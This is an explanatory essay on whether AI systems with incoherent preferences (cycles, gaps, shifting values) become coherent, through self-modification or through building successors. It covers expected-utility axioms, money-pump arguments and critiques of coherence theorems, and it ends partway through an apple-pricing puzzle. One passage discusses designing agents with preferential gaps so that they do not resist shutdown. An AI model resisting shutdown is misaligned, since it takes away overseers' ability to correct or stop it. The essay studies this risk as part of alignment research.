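# Do AI systems without coherent preferences become coherent agents by changing themselves or by building successors?

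## What does it mean for an AI system to lack coherent preferences?

Theories of advanced AI often model an AI system as an agent with coherent preferences, which are roughly preferences that fit a single scale of better and worse. In every choice, including risky ones, such an agent picks the option that scores highest on average. A real system may not start out with preferences like these. It may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, leave some pairs of options unranked, or change its preferences with the wording of a question. People who think about the long-run behaviour of AI disagree about what happens to such a system once it becomes powerful, and much of the reasoning about risks from AI starts by assuming coherent agents.

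Suppose a very capable system without coherent preferences gains control of a large stock of land, factories and computing hardware. It could use them to build hospitals, plant forest or build telescopes. Comparing these two at a time, it prefers hospitals to forest, forest to telescopes, and telescopes to hospitals. It has no settled view on whether a library would be better than any of them, and on some days it ranks telescopes last. A coherent agent could end up in charge of these resources in two ways. The system could deliberately change its own preferences or its way of making decisions (self-modification). Or it could stay as it is and become a builder, creating a separate agent with one consistent ranking (a successor) and handing over the resources, perhaps only because the successor would manage them more efficiently. In either case, the end state is the set of preferences that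 finally controls the resources.

Someone could expect AI systems to become coherent and still have no idea which coherent preferences they will end up with. Two AI builders that start with quite different incoherent preferences might end up with much the same coherent ones, in which case the quirks of their human designers would have little effect on the outcome. Or an accident of training might determine what happens to every acre of land.

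### The standard definition

Decision theorists start from a preference relation, which describes how an agent compares options two at a time. X ≽ Y means that the agent considers X at least as good as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between X and Y when both hold.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If every option had a certain outcome, any numbers in the right order would do. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why order isn't enough when options are risky. One gamble has even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, so their averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the best outcome's number from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's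 average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better. Ranking gambles therefore depends on the sizes of the differences between the numbers as well as their order.

Preferences over lotteries give utility numbers their meaning. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. In the encyclopedia's example, someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can adjust the odds in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until this person finds it exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be 3/4, and if they are set at 1 and 5, it must be 4. The zero and the unit are free choices, as with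 temperature, and the person's preferences determine the rest.

This works only if the preferences are orderly enough. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Faced with Bangkok and Cardiff, the traveller ranks one above the other or holds them exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
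- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then a chance p of X with Z otherwise is better than the same chance p of Y with Z otherwise, for any Z and any p above 0. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers "heads Bangkok, tails stay home" to "heads Amsterdam, tails stay home".
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between X and Z is worse than Y, with neither chance equal to 0 or 1. A traveller who would refuse every risk of Amsterdam for the sake of Cardiff, however tiny the risk, and take Bangkok instead, breaks this axiom.

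Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when its preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. The proof builds this function much as in the holiday example. Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes, with Amsterdam worst and Cardiff best. Continuity, together with the other axioms, ensures that some chance of Cardiff makes a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. That chance, 3/4 in the example, becomes Bangkok's utility. Independence then lets us replace Bangkok with its matching gamble inside any larger lottery. A coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, and 3/8 is the average of the two utilities, 3/4 and 0. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to some chance of Cardiff, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

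An agent's preferences are coherent if they rank lotteries by the expected value of a single utility function over a stated set of outcomes. The agent need not represent this function internally. The function is a compact summary of the agent's preferences. With ten outcomes, there are infinitely many lotteries to compare, but ten numbers are enough to determine every comparison.

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, a scholarly overview, counts theorems of this kind as the most compelling arguments that rational choices maximise expected utility. That may be right, but the theorems establish only what is true of an agent if it satisfies the axioms. Showing that an AI system would satisfy them, or suffer for breaking them, requires another argument. The usual one is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

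### Cycles, gaps and shifts

A system can fall short of this standard in several ways, and the differences between them matter. The hospital-forest-telescope cycle breaks transitivity. No numbers can represent it, since hospitals would need a higher number than forests, forests a higher one than telescopes, and telescopes a higher one than hospitals. To turn the cycle into a ranking, the system has to give up at least one of its current preferences.

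Preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares cars A and B by speed, because speed stands out for that pair, then B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. The philosopher Larry Temkin is among those who see no reason for transitivity to hold in such a case. John Broome, also a philosopher, replies that a fully described option can't become better or worse merely because of what it is compared with. If the comparison does change what the buyer gets, the description of the option should include that change, and the cycle disappears. Broome's reply is reasonable, but anyone who may redescribe the options freely can make any cycle disappear, a problem that comes up again below.

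A preferential gap violates completeness and is easy to mistake for indifference. In both cases the agent prefers neither option, but with a gap, slightly improving one option doesn't settle the choice. Suppose someone is choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots that each hold ten dollar bills would make them prefer that pot. Most likely, they still prefer neither after the dollar is added.

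Some economists hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. On that view, whatever the owner has to pick reveals a preference, so completeness is automatic. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the encyclopedia, think of a preference as a judgement that explains choices. On that view, a person can pick arbitrarily without having judged anything, and it's doubtful that anyone must be able to say whether two more people learning to read is better than two more people living to sixty. The improvement test seems to support the second view, because it separates two states of mind that a single forced choice would lump together.

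Many decision theorists require only that someone with gaps in their preferences be able to fill them without breaking the other rules. A completion is a full ranking that keeps all the existing preferences and fills the gaps. Removing a cycle means giving up at least one existing preference, but a gap can be filled without giving up any. There may be many completions, though, and the existing preferences may give no basis for choosing between them.

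Designers can also leave gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) proposes AI agents that rank short courses of events against each other, and long ones against each other, but have no preference between any short one and any long one. The aim is that such an agent wouldn't care enough about when it gets shut down to resist. Because its preferences are incomplete, no utility function can represent them.

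Finally, a system's preferences may vary with context or over time. Such a system may still satisfy all four axioms at any given moment. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) stresses that the theorem concerns preferences at a single point in time. No theorem of this kind requires an agent to keep the same utility function afterwards. The axioms do not rule out refusing an ice cream and accepting the same offer a second later, even though this looks inconsistent, unless we treat both as choices between the same two outcomes. This report uses the term "malleable values" for learned influences on decisions that vary in strength with context and can change with experience. A system with malleable values may have no faulty comparison to correct at any moment, but it lacks a reason to let its ranking on Monday govern its choices on Tuesday.

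### Coherent about what?

The definition above needs the phrase "over a stated set of outcomes" because, without that restriction, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows why. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history of the universe. For any policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy earns 1 at every step and any other behaviour earns less, so the policy maximises U perfectly. (If an agent could gain extra steps by deviating, U should be 0 at every step after the first deviation.) Shah's examples of perfect expected utility maximisers include a robot that just twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A". The same construction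 works for every other system, so knowing that a system maximises some utility function doesn't help us predict how it will behave.

Ngo illustrates the same problem with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at an instant, and the traveller could have stayed put, this looks like a cycle that cost $150. But if outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may just enjoy making the round trip.

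Ngo gives two reasons to doubt that preferences should be defined only over states of the world. First, many sensible goals concern histories. An author may want at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world contains enough information to show whether that happened. Second, nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home older, with new memories and perhaps a sunburn, and the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about such differences. We can call the journey incoherent only if we choose to ignore them. Ngo concludes that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour.

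That seems to go too far. The claim that a system is coherent regains its content if we fix the outcomes and specify what the system would choose from every menu, including those it never faces.

Ten fixed outcomes form 45 pairs, so there are about 35 trillion possible patterns of strict choice between the outcomes in each pair. Only about 3.6 million of those patterns, roughly one in ten million, follow a ranking. An observer would therefore learn a lot from finding that an agent's choices followed one.

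The twitching robot shows why the counterfactual part matters. Suppose twitching causes hospitals to be built, while keeping still would cause a forest to be planted. The robot twitches, so an observer might conclude that it prefers hospitals. But if the controls are rewired so that twitching plants the forest, the robot still twitches, whereas an agent that wanted hospitals would have changed what it did. No strict preference between hospitals and forest fits both cases. A utility function over those outcomes fits only if it assigns them equal utility, and then it can't be used to predict what the robot will do. This is compatible with Shah's argument, which is against inferring that a system has goals from its intelligence alone, with no further facts about the system. For the system with the land and factories, the obvious outcomes to fix are the final uses of the resources.

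### What coherence is not

Intelligence is different from having coherent preferences. Shah imagines an agent that can predict the world very accurately and knows how to steer it, but whose actions don't depend on any of that knowledge. Shah readily agrees that nobody would be likely to build such an agent, but then the case for expecting AI systems to have goals rests on what people are likely to build. Conversely, a thermostat isn't intelligent, but it is easy to describe as maximising closeness to 20 degrees.

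Coherence is also not the same as goal-directedness, the looser idea of behaviour that aims at some result. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) follows Shah in arguing that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, including histories that nobody would describe as pursuing a goal.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts this argument but tries to recover the connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. It proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser of expected utility. A chess program meets this definition because asking which move would help it win is far quicker than working through its code by hand. The twitching robot doesn't, because a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts it perfectly well.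 A program that modelled the whole universe and then worked out which twitch maximised some peculiar utility function would be longer and no more accurate.

Shah replies that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by supposing that the laptop wants something, and they needn't fear a takeover by laptops. This objection counts more against the version of the proposal that depends on who is predicting than against the version about the shortest program. But finding the shortest program for an advanced AI system would require already knowing most of its behaviour. The proposal seems pretty good as an account of what people mean by a goal, but it doesn't help much in finding out in advance whether a new system will have one.

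A system can also pursue goals effectively without being coherent. The one with circular preferences might be excellent at building hospitals on the days when it builds them.

Finally, coherent preferences need not be permanent. An agent could switch to a different utility function every midnight and still satisfy all four axioms each day. It might plant a forest on Monday and clear it on Tuesday. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* uses "strong coherence" to mean something much more demanding, that a system has "immutable terminal goals" and its decisions approximately maximise one fixed utility function over states of the world. Humans and other animals don't fit that description well, and the essay suggests that contextual influences explain their decisions better.

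## Does incoherence cost a system anything it cares about?

The usual argument that incoherence leaves a system worse off starts with preferences that form a cycle. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, but pays a penny to get pineapple instead. The diner then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. The diner now has the original slice of mushroom pizza and one penny less.

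Accepting all three offers is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and just as good in the rest. Refusing every offer would have left the diner with the same slice and the penny. If the diner's preference for pineapple is too weak to be worth a penny, we can imagine a stronger one, and the diner could lose time instead of money. The argument doesn't establish which preference the diner should give up, since any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would stop the diner from paying to end up with the original slice.

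The system with the land and factories could do the same thing on a larger scale. It could clear a forest to build a hospital, pull down the hospital to build a telescope, and remove the telescope to replant the forest. Nobody would have to trick it into doing this, and it would use up resources worth much more than a penny.

### Can foresight prevent the loss?

The diner loses the penny by considering one offer at a time. A diner who knew all three offers in advance would see that accepting onion at the second offer means ending up with mushroom, because they would swap onion for mushroom at the third. They prefer pineapple to mushroom, so they would buy the pineapple for a penny and keep it by refusing the onion.

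Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book defending expected utility as a requirement of rationality, describes a different series of offers that defeats foresight too. Suppose the diner starts with onion and knows that these offers will come in order, stopping as soon as the diner accepts one:

1. Pay a penny to keep the onion slice.
2. Swap the onion for pineapple.
3. Swap the onion for mushroom.

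The diner reasons backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, the diner would take the mushroom. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and the diner would take the pineapple. That makes the first offer a choice between paying a penny for onion and ending up with pineapple, so the diner pays the penny. Refusing all three offers would have kept the onion slice for free. If small sums never change the diner's preferences, a longer series of offers can cost the diner more than a million dollars.

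The diner could resolve in advance to refuse every offer. But at the third offer, the diner would then have to keep the onion despite preferring the mushroom. Someone with cyclic preferences who faces these offers has to either lose something or act against a current preference.

### From cycles to expected utility

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, extended this reasoning from cycles to every departure from expected utility. Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) derives von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that make a system lose resources without benefit. *The basic AI drives* (2008) predicts from this that AI systems that can improve themselves will try to approximate rational economic behaviour unless something counteracts the tendency.

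Yudkowsky restates the case with more examples. In one, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than she started with. No consistent exchange rate between apples and oranges could explain her trades. Yudkowsky holds that a large family of theorems supports the same conclusion, that an agent that never defeats itself in this way must look as if it maximises expected utility. He also warns that his examples are not proofs, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve.

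The full argument has two premises: an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue them. If both are true, such systems will maximise expected utility. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the first premise by checking what the theorems cited for it actually prove.

| Theorem | Starting point | Conclusion |
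|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries with known probabilities | The preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when they maximise expected utility |
| Savage | Preferences between acts with uncertain results | An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms acts as if it had both probabilities and utilities |
| Dutch book | Degrees of belief that determine which bets an agent accepts | A set of bets can guarantee a loss exactly when the beliefs break the rules of probability |
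| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions | The beliefs have the structure of probabilities |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences over the results of actions in each set of circumstances | No other policy dominates the agent's policy exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they concern beliefs. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. They would value a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails at 1.04 apples, so they would trade a whole apple for it and be certain to lose 0.2 apples. We can't infer from this loss whether their preferences have cycles or gaps.

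Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument behind the examples. It connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. It therefore can't show that an agent with gaps or cycles in its preferences will lose anything.

Thornley finds the error in Omohundro's derivation at the same place. Avoiding vulnerabilities rules out cycles, but Omohundro then treats the options as if they formed a single ranking, which doesn't follow if the agent has preferential gaps. Suppose a system prefers a hospital with 100 beds (A) to the same hospital with 99 beds (A⁻), and has a preferential gap between a library (B) and either hospital. These preferences contain no cycle. But if having no preference between two options means giving them the same number,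 A and A⁻ must both get the same number as B, and therefore as each other, even though the system prefers A. The derivation also leaves out continuity, and its treatment of risk simplifies an argument by the economist Jerry Green, who assumes every axiom except independence.

Critics object that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page, applies the term to any theorem on which an agent must be consistent in some way or else suffer some penalty, a definition that Dutch book arguments easily meet. Thornley replies that the narrow definition matches earlier usage, and that theorems of the looser kind don't support the conclusion about advanced AI. The two sides largely agree about what each theorem proves, so they seem to be arguing mostly about a label. An advocate of the original argument still needs some reason to think that gaps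 in its preferences lose a system something it cares about.

### A money pump for gaps

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that might make a system with incoherent preferences lose something it cares about. Suppose the system has a site and a plan for a 100-bed hospital, and someone offers a library instead. The system doesn't prefer the hospital to the library, so it may accept. Then someone offers a 99-bed hospital in place of the library. Again the system has no preference, so it may accept. It ends up with 99 beds when it could have had 100, even though it knew about both offers from the start.

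The diner preferred to trade at every step, but this system doesn't prefer either trade. It could refuse either offer without going against its preferences, and refusing either one would prevent the loss. Thornley proposes a policy that guarantees the system will avoid the loss by never choosing an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the 100-bed hospital, the system may not take the 99-bed one, so it keeps the library. It doesn't have to go against its preferences to do this, since it never preferred the 99-bed hospital to the library.

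Thornley shows that the policy will never clash with the agent's preferences if those strict preferences are transitive, the agent knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the policy now forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The policy would clash with the agent's preferences if the only other option, Z, were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so every remaining option would be worse than X. The agent would have foreseen this and kept X.

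For many ordinary trades, the agent needs to remember its past options but doesn't need to know the future. If it can always keep what it has without penalty, it can make sure that its holding is never worse than anything it has turned down. It does this by accepting any offer it prefers to its holding, and refusing any offer that is worse than something it turned down earlier. These rules could conflict only if the holding were already worse than something the agent had turned down, which the rules prevent.

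Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. On his view, a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. Once the system holds the library, the 100-bed hospital is gone, and caring about it is like caring about a sunk cost. Both the library and the 99-bed hospital are then permissible choices, so the only safe course is to refuse the first trade. Gustafsson accepts that this kind of caution blocks Chang's pump, and then builds another one that exploits the caution. The system starts with the 100-bed hospital and knows that these offers will come in order, stopping when it accepts one:

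1. Take a hospital with 99 beds.
2. Take a hospital with 98 beds.
3. Take the library.
4. Take a slightly smaller library.

At the fourth offer, the system might keep its hospital or take the smaller library. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the smaller library and can't lead to anything the system prefers to the full-sized one, so a cautious system would accept the full-sized library. At the second offer, it might then choose either 98 beds or the full-sized library. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with 98 beds and can't lead to anything it prefers to 99. So it accepts the first offer and gets 99 beds, although it could have kept all 100 by refusing every offer.

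A system that followed Thornley's policy would avoid this too. It would refuse 99 beds and 98 beds. It might then take the library, but if it refused, it couldn't later take the smaller library. At worst, it would end up with the full-sized library or its original hospital, neither of which is worse than the other.

A system that keeps a record of what it has turned down will avoid the loss, whether or not a rational agent may let past options guide its choices in this way. Gustafsson says his arguments don't aim to show that avoiding cycles is useful, or that anyone is likely to meet a money pump. He assumes that a combination of preferences is irrational in every situation if it forces an irrational choice in some possible situation. That may be a sensible principle for a theory of rationality, but it doesn't help much in predicting what an AI system will lose.

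Preference gaps raise a further problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the owner of a Fabergé egg and a wedding album has no preference between them, even when a dollar is added to one. A coin flip decides which item goes in which of two boxes, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances as the right one, with a dollar added to either prize. But however the coin lands, the owner has no preference between what the two boxes actually contain. Some philosophers conclude that the owner may take either box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that the owner must prefer the left box, because it gives the same chances of better prizes. This seems right, and an agent can have that preference without ever deciding between the egg and the album.

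### Preferences about risk

Preferences can also be incoherent without cycles or gaps. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Each option in the second pair is a 50% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, so this pattern violates the independence axiom.

Yudkowsky describes how incoherence could cost a player two cents. A switch can be set to $1 million or to a 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts at $1 million. Someone will flip a coin, and the player gets nothing if it lands heads and whatever the switch is set to if it lands tails. Before the flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the $1 million is now certain if chosen, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back.

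*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can violate independence without losing money this way. It draws on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and judges every choice only by what is still possible. An agent that gives up the second condition can keep its attitude to risk. It picks the best overall plan before the flip and sticks to it afterwards. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Such an agent pays at most one penny, gets the $5 million gamble in return, and refuses to move the switch back.

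The essay claims the same immunity for an agent that merely predicts its later choices and plans around them. That seems to be a mistake. Suppose the switch starts at the $5 million gamble, and the player knows that after tails they will be offered a chance to move it for a penny, and that they will accept. Before the flip, the player prefers the $5 million gamble, so paying a penny now to lock the switch looks worthwhile. But the player could have kept that gamble for free by refusing the later offer, as a player who could stick to a plan would.

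Satisfying all of the axioms doesn't rule out every kind of dominated choice either, at least in some infinite settings. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* considers infinitely many possible states of the world, numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., each with probability zero. Suppose one act gives 1/n more utility than another in state n, so it is better in every state. The first thousand states together have probability zero, and the improvement in every other state is less than a thousandth, so the difference in expected utility is at most a thousandth. The same reasoning works for any number of states, so the difference must be zero, and an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between the two acts. Standard probability theory doesn't allow every numbered state to have probability zero, because their probabilities must add up to one. The result is a problem for the most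 general version of Savage's theory, but probably not for a physical machine that can distinguish only finitely many states.

### Losses without an exploiter

A common reply to all of these examples is that nobody will run a money pump on an AI system. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) has no exploiter. At each step in its model, the agent's action determines the world's next state with certainty, and only the final state matters. The theorem shows that some policies aren't optimal for any assignment of values to final states, unless every final state has the same value.

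Suppose an agent could turn the world into any state at any step, but always leaves it as it is. Leaving a forest alone is optimal only if the agent prefers no other state to it. The same is true of every other state, so the policy is optimal only for an agent that values all states equally.

The general proof works backwards from the final states. Let V(S, t) be the value of the best final state the agent can reach from state S at time t. Suppose at some step the agent could move to A or B from either of two states, and moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, V(A, t) must equal V(B, t), and the final states the agent reaches from A and from B must be equally valuable. These equalities can form a chain, with X as valuable as Y and Y as valuable as Z. If the chain links every final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value. Otherwise,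 it is also optimal for some non-uniform values.

The theorem avoids the problem of Shah's twitching robot because it fixes the outcomes in advance. Wentworth and Lorell expect the general lesson to hold in more realistic settings, but their proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state of the world.

But a policy can fail this test without losing anything. Suppose the system gets one of three sites. If the north site's options are the 100-bed hospital and the library, it would build the library. If the east site's options are the 99-bed hospital and the library, it would build the hospital. On the south site it could build either hospital, and it would build the one with 100 beds. These choices are all optimal only if the three buildings have equal value. Yet if the system has a gap between the library and each hospital, it never builds something worse than the other option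 for that site.

If the system owns all three sites, it loses something. It gets a library, a 99-bed hospital and a 100-bed hospital, but it could have had a library and two 100-bed hospitals by building a 100-bed hospital in the north and the library in the east. Thornley's policy prevents this if the system applies it to the whole set of buildings. Once the library is built in the north, a 99-bed hospital in the east would complete a set that is worse than one the system has already turned down. So a system with gaps in its preferences can waste resources even if nobody exploits it, when it makes many separate decisions and keeps no overall account of them. As it makes more decisions, it has more to keep track of, and filling the gaps might eventually be easier than tracking them all.

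### When the losses matter

The premise that advanced systems won't pursue dominated strategies is also weaker than it looks. To exploit a system's cyclic preferences, an outsider has to know about them, want to take advantage of them, and control something the system wants to trade for. An outsider with that much power might do better with lies or threats, which work on coherent agents too.

Companies face intense competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the cycles rarely do much harm, or because voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off, since effort spent removing every inconsistency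 could instead improve the system in other ways. Competition and training probably remove the incoherence that causes frequent, large losses and leave much of the rest.

Developers could also train for coherence directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalising AI models during training when their behaviour violates the axioms of theorems like Savage's. A model trained this way might become more coherent even if its inconsistencies had never left it worse off.

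Cyclic preferences are the kind of incoherence with the strongest case against them. A commenter on Thornley's article proved a theorem about an agent that has a price for every swap between possible worlds. Suppose no series of swaps can return the agent to its starting world with less money. If it would pay to move from world A to world B and from B to C, then it would have to be paid to move from C back to A. Thornley accepts the theorem but notes that it rules out only cycles. A system with cyclic preferences loses out when it keeps acting on them, the same options keep recurring, and each change uses up something it values. Even then, the system might not do anything about the loss.

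A system with gaps in its preferences can lose out, but it can avoid this if its strict preferences are transitive and it keeps track of what it has given up. A system that violates independence loses out if it reconsiders at every step, but needn't if it can commit to a plan. The case against violating continuity is weaker still. The traveller who won't accept any risk of Amsterdam would pay a penny to remove that risk, whether it was one in ten or one in a trillion. That may be a poor use of a penny, but it does remove the risk, and Gustafsson concedes that this is only almost a money pump.

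Money pump arguments normally assume fixed preferences, so they don't cover a system whose preferences change over time. Such a system can still waste resources. If it plants a forest on Monday, clears it on Tuesday and plants it again on Wednesday, it ends up with the same forest it had on Monday and fewer resources. This is a loss by its preferences on all three days if it had some other use for those resources under each day's preferences. But if its preferences change only once, clearing the forest on Tuesday may be the best way to satisfy its new preferences, and the clearing is then a loss only by its Monday preferences.

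## Would an incoherent system have a reason to repair itself?

An observer can see that the pizza diner has lost a penny for nothing, but it doesn't follow that the diner will do anything about it. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) lists three main ways in which losses like this could make systems more coherent:

- The system could have an incentive to reform its own preferences.
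- The people or processes that make the system could have an incentive to make it more coherent, either by design or by selecting for success.
- Coherent systems could have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

None of these requires anyone to know about coherence arguments. For example, a developer who sees a shopping assistant wasting money will want to fix it.

Sometimes only the people who make or own an AI system have a reason to change it. Suppose an AI assistant values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. Its preferences can be coherent, because a red ball on Tuesday may be a different outcome from a red ball on Wednesday. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the assistant then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better. This gives the owner a reason to change the assistant, even though the assistant has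 no internal conflict to fix.

Competition can also make coherent systems more common without any system wanting to change. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of replicators, each with a random set of reflexes that turn one local situation into another. Some turn A into B, B into C, and C back into A, so they make no progress. Those that never undo their own work reach useful situations more often, so they leave more copies. Once coherent replicators are common, they can also exploit the incoherent ones. A commenter on the essay points out that this only works if coherence uses few resources. Suppose a coherent agent takes one unit of time per step, while its rival takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If one mistake ruins the attempt, the rival still has a better than even chance of finishing first on any task of up to 68 steps.

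Self-reform is different because it depends on what happens inside the system. Shah's twitching robot maximises some utility function, so it may seem to have nothing to reform. Grace replies that an observer's ability to describe behaviour as coherent doesn't make the system coherent. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user pays $6 for less access than the $5 membership offered. The assistant may just like agreeing to things. But if it prefers both better memberships and saving money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is working against itself and may have a reason to change.

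### What self-repair requires

AI Impacts suggests that a system will reform itself only if something like these four conditions hold: it can detect the flaw, the risk of loss is large enough to make the flaw a priority, the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. The pressure towards coherence may therefore be real but often too weak to matter.

A cycle can be hard to detect because it is a relationship between several preferences. The system with the land and factories could examine its preference for hospitals over forest and find nothing wrong with it. It has to consider all three comparisons together, and a thousand outcomes contain about 166 million sets of three. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suggests that intelligence may make the problem worse. A more intelligent system can draw finer distinctions, so it has more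 preferences that could conflict, and the conflicts are harder to recognise. Bales offers this only as a reason for doubt, and a more intelligent system would presumably also be better at looking for conflicts.

The risk of loss may be small too. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that there is little evidence that incoherence does people much harm, or that people fail to learn to avoid it when it does. An AI system that makes millions of decisions a day could lose more than a person would. But incoherence comes in degrees. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) measure how incoherent a bookmaker's odds are by how much a gambler can be certain of winning from the bookmaker, relative to the scale of the bets. Their measure is for betting odds, but the same idea applies to preferences. A system that loses a penny for every million dollars it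 handles would probably gain more by improving something else.

The system might also stop the loss without making its preferences coherent. A commenter on Grace's article suggests that a creature could install an easy defence against one particular money pump, which would reduce the pressure to do anything more. Joe Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023), describes someone with cyclic preferences who uses resolute choice, settling on one of the available options in advance and sticking to it. This prevents the loss in that situation, though their preferences remain cyclic.

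Early writers on the subject reasoned that AI systems could modify themselves more easily than humans can because they are made of code. Bales is unsure that we should expect them to modify themselves to avoid exploitation. Even a system that can rewrite its code has to identify which part to rewrite.

### The apple puzzle

Grace isn't sure that a truly incoherent creature's own preferences give it a reason to reform, though it may seem obvious that a system would want to avoid a loss. Her doubt comes from a puzzle about a system that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2.

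This system is willing to buy an apple for $2 and then sell it for $1. It is indifferent to each trade, but together they leave it a dollar poorer. It is equally willing to buy an apple for $1 and sell it for $2, which leaves it a dollar richer. If we string these trades together, the system seems indifferent between having $9, $10 and $11, and eventually between $10 and a million dollars.

The same is true of every combination of apples and dollars. To gain x apples and y dollars, the system can make 2x + y purchases at $1 each and x + y sales at $2 each. This leaves it with (2x + y) − (x + y) = x more apples and 2(x + y) − (2x + y) = y more dollars. (If either number of trades is negative, the system trades in the opposite direction at the same price.) This also affects other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple when apples are priced at $2 and two apples when they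 are priced at $1.

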